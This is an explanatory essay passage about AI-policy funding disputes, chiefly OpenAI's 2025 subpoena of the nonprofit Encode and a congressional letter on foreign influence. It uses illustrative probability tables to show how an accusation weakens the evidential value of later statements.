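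This letter was also a request, and it contains no finding against anyone. One footnote cites a Fox News report of a grand jury investigation into Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China who funds left-wing groups. The report appeared in June, before the letter, so the letter can't have prompted the investigation, and a grand jury investigation isn't a finding of guilt. Anyone using the letter as proof of foreign influence would have to point to something the department did afterwards, such as bringing a charge or requiring a group to register.

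The letter also has little to do with the safety philanthropies. Gooden and the other signers named none of them. They were concerned with opposition to data centres, and with Chinese and Russian state media that attack American export controls. But some safety groups want those controls tightened. One signer, Nathaniel Moran, had introduced a bill the month before to make AI companies report dangerous capabilities, so he evidently saw no conflict between regulating AI and worrying about foreign money.

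Three other House Republicans had asked the FBI director and the president's science advisers for a briefing on foreign influence in June, The Washington Times (2026) reported. They also cited the Bitcoin Policy Institute, so on that evidence the two letters share a root source. But they cited a second group as well, Power the Future, whose report concerned billionaires who fund American nonprofits to turn opinion against data centres. A reader who meets both reports in one letter could easily come away thinking that American donors are part of a Chinese campaign. Evidence about Singham's money says nothing about Moskovitz's. (Singham, for his part, denies working at the direction of the Chinese Communist Party.)

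### OpenAI's subpoena of Encode

A subpoena carries legal force that a letter from Congress members usually lacks. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena from OpenAI on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, Goldman (2025) reported that OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Musk over its change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, and that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI suspected that competitors were paying its critics. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" on who funds them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

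OpenAI had some grounds for thinking that Musk was looking for allies. Court filings from August 2025 indicated that he had approached Mark Zuckerberg about financing a takeover of OpenAI, though Fortune (2026) reported that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed a letter of intent or made a bid. According to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025), a federal judge also refused that month to dismiss OpenAI's claims that Musk had harassed the company and made a "sham bid" for it, so OpenAI could try to prove them.

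None of this was evidence about Encode, and one of OpenAI's clues about another group, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, was wrong. The group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, but the owners, an elderly couple, explained that their street used to be called Tesla Street.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the subpoena's nine requests, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduced them in full. Six concerned Musk and his associates or bids for OpenAI, and two of those also covered Meta and the Future of Life Institute. The other three went further:

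- all of Encode's funders, with the amount and date of each contribution
- everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance and structure
- everything it had about SB 53, including any coordination with Musk.

Kwon said that asking for "all" documents is standard and that lawyers then negotiate the scope down. He also said that OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53 and only wanted to know who was behind Encode's brief. But he added that the company had also been asking who funded Encode's work on the bill, so its questions went beyond the lawsuit.

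Encode replied that Musk didn't fund it and that it wouldn't hand over any documents. Calvin also wrote that nobody at Encode had ever spoken to Musk. Kwon gives a similar account, in which Encode's side said it didn't have some of the material and wouldn't answer the other requests. Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence, then closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

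The related court rulings didn't decide whether Encode had to comply. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, Field (2025) quoted a judge who had allowed discovery about Musk's bid but was reconsidering in August, "having seen the scope" of what OpenAI sought. In *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, Koenig (2025) reported that a magistrate judge ruled at the end of that month that further discovery on the bid and any role Meta had in it would have to wait. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, according to Tabios (2026) in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but the verdict doesn't show who funded Encode.

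The subpoena did produce one useful piece of evidence, Encode's specific denial that Musk funded it. Encode could have refused every request without mentioning Musk's money, and a false statement in a legal response would have been risky because Musk's own records might contradict it. Suppose an evaluator initially put the chance that Musk funded Encode at 10%, and would expect such a denial from 95% of groups he hadn't funded but only 20% of groups he had. The denial would lower that estimate to about 2%.

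Encode's refusal to list all its funders is much less informative. Many nonprofits protect their donors' privacy whoever the donors are, and Mowshowitz argued that the request infringed the constitutional freedom of association. If 90% of groups with an embarrassing donor would refuse, and 80% of groups without one would too, a refusal should raise a 20% suspicion of an embarrassing donor to only 22%.

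### Why people say less afterwards

Field counted at least seven nonprofits that had reported subpoenas from OpenAI. The Midas Project, whose income the year before was under $75,000, received one, and so did its founder, Tyler Johnston. Johnston said that insurers then refused to cover the group, at least one because of the dispute. Complying in full would also have meant giving OpenAI records of confidential conversations with its former employees. Former employees will probably be more hesitant to talk to a watchdog next time, and advocates who have seen a lawyer ask for every message about a bill may discuss bills by phone instead of in writing.

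Encode also became guarded. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 before telling the full story, because he didn't want the bill to become "a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting". It would have been a mistake to read this tactical silence as a sign that Encode had something to hide. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the group had worried about leaks of its texts and its conversations with legislators. She also kept her criticism of OpenAI measured because Encode would go on meeting the company's lobbyists in other states, so her restraint is poor evidence that she thought OpenAI had behaved reasonably.

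This example uses invented numbers to show how much evidence an accusation can destroy. Suppose a reporter asks an adviser, "Did you help to write this clause?" Before hearing the answer, the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the adviser helped. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the chance of hearing a particular answer, first if the adviser helped and then if the adviser didn't.

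| Answer | Chances before any accusation | New estimate | Chances after an accusation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 60% / 10% | 72% | 10% / 1% | 81% |
| No comment | 20% / 10% | 46% | 50% / 39% | 35% |
| "No" | 20% / 80% | 10% | 40% / 60% | 22% |

Before anyone makes an accusation, a "no" is good evidence that an adviser didn't help, because one who had would usually be happy to say so. After an accusation, many advisers who helped will deny it or stay silent, as will nearly all who didn't. A "no" then lowers the estimate by 8 points instead of 20, and silence raises it by 5 instead of 16.

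After an accusation, a "yes" is stronger evidence because it is now a statement against interest, but it also becomes rare. With these numbers, the reporter would hear "yes" 25% of the time before the accusation and less than 4% of the time after it. Most of the answers a reporter collects after a scandal breaks therefore barely change the estimate.

### Dating the evidence

An evaluator should therefore note when the accusation first appeared and sort the evidence by whether it was created before or after that date, regardless of when it became public. The Buchanan hiring records became public in 2026, but they describe an arrangement made in 2021, so they should be weighed as documents from before the dispute.

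The relevant date is when the speaker learned of the accusation, which can be earlier than its publication. A spokesperson who answers a reporter's questions the day before a hostile article appears already knows of the accusation. The accusation also has to concern the same matter as the speaker's statement. Matheny told RAND staff about the think tank's part in the executive order in late October 2023, after Politico's article on Horizon but before its article on RAND and the order. By then he had reason to be careful about Open Philanthropy's money, but less reason to be careful about the order.

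| Evidence | Timing | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan's hiring and pay records | Before the accusation of donor influence | Reliable on the route, the pay and the duties |
| OpenAI's letter to Newsom on SB 53 | Before Calvin publicly accused it of trying to weaken the bill | Reliable on what OpenAI asked for |
| Encode's response to the subpoena | After the accusation, in a legal process | Useful where it is specific |
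| Kwon's posts about the subpoena | After Calvin's accusation, in public | Weak on motives; stronger where Encode agrees |
| Buchanan's statement to the Examiner | After the accusation, to a reporter | Weak, except where records support it |

OpenAI's letter shows why the rule has to apply to accusers too. Goldman reported that, while the bill was still being negotiated, the company urged California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. After Calvin's accusation, Kwon described the company's position as "comments for harmonization". The letter is a better source because it records the actual request, though Kwon's description isn't false. Calvin argued that the change could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements, and readers can judge his argument by reading the request, without deciding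 whom to trust.

Evidence produced after an accusation is still useful if there is some check on the speaker. Witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, and a party that produces documents in a lawsuit can face penalties for hiding others. An evaluator should separate this evidence from press statements made in the same weeks, and should give a lawyer's written objection less weight than sworn testimony. Encode's response to OpenAI falls somewhere between a press statement and testimony.

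Statements made before an accusation can also be biased. In July 2025, a month before the subpoena, Encode announced that the amendments to SB 53 would "codify" the recommendations of Newsom's experts. A year later, Revanur gave Encode's negotiating much of the credit for keeping internal deployment in the bill. Encode made the first statement before it had to worry about OpenAI's lawyers, but it was then trying to win Newsom's signature and had good reason to credit his experts. Encode's private messages from July 2025 would be better evidence than either statement, if Encode didn't choose which ones to release.
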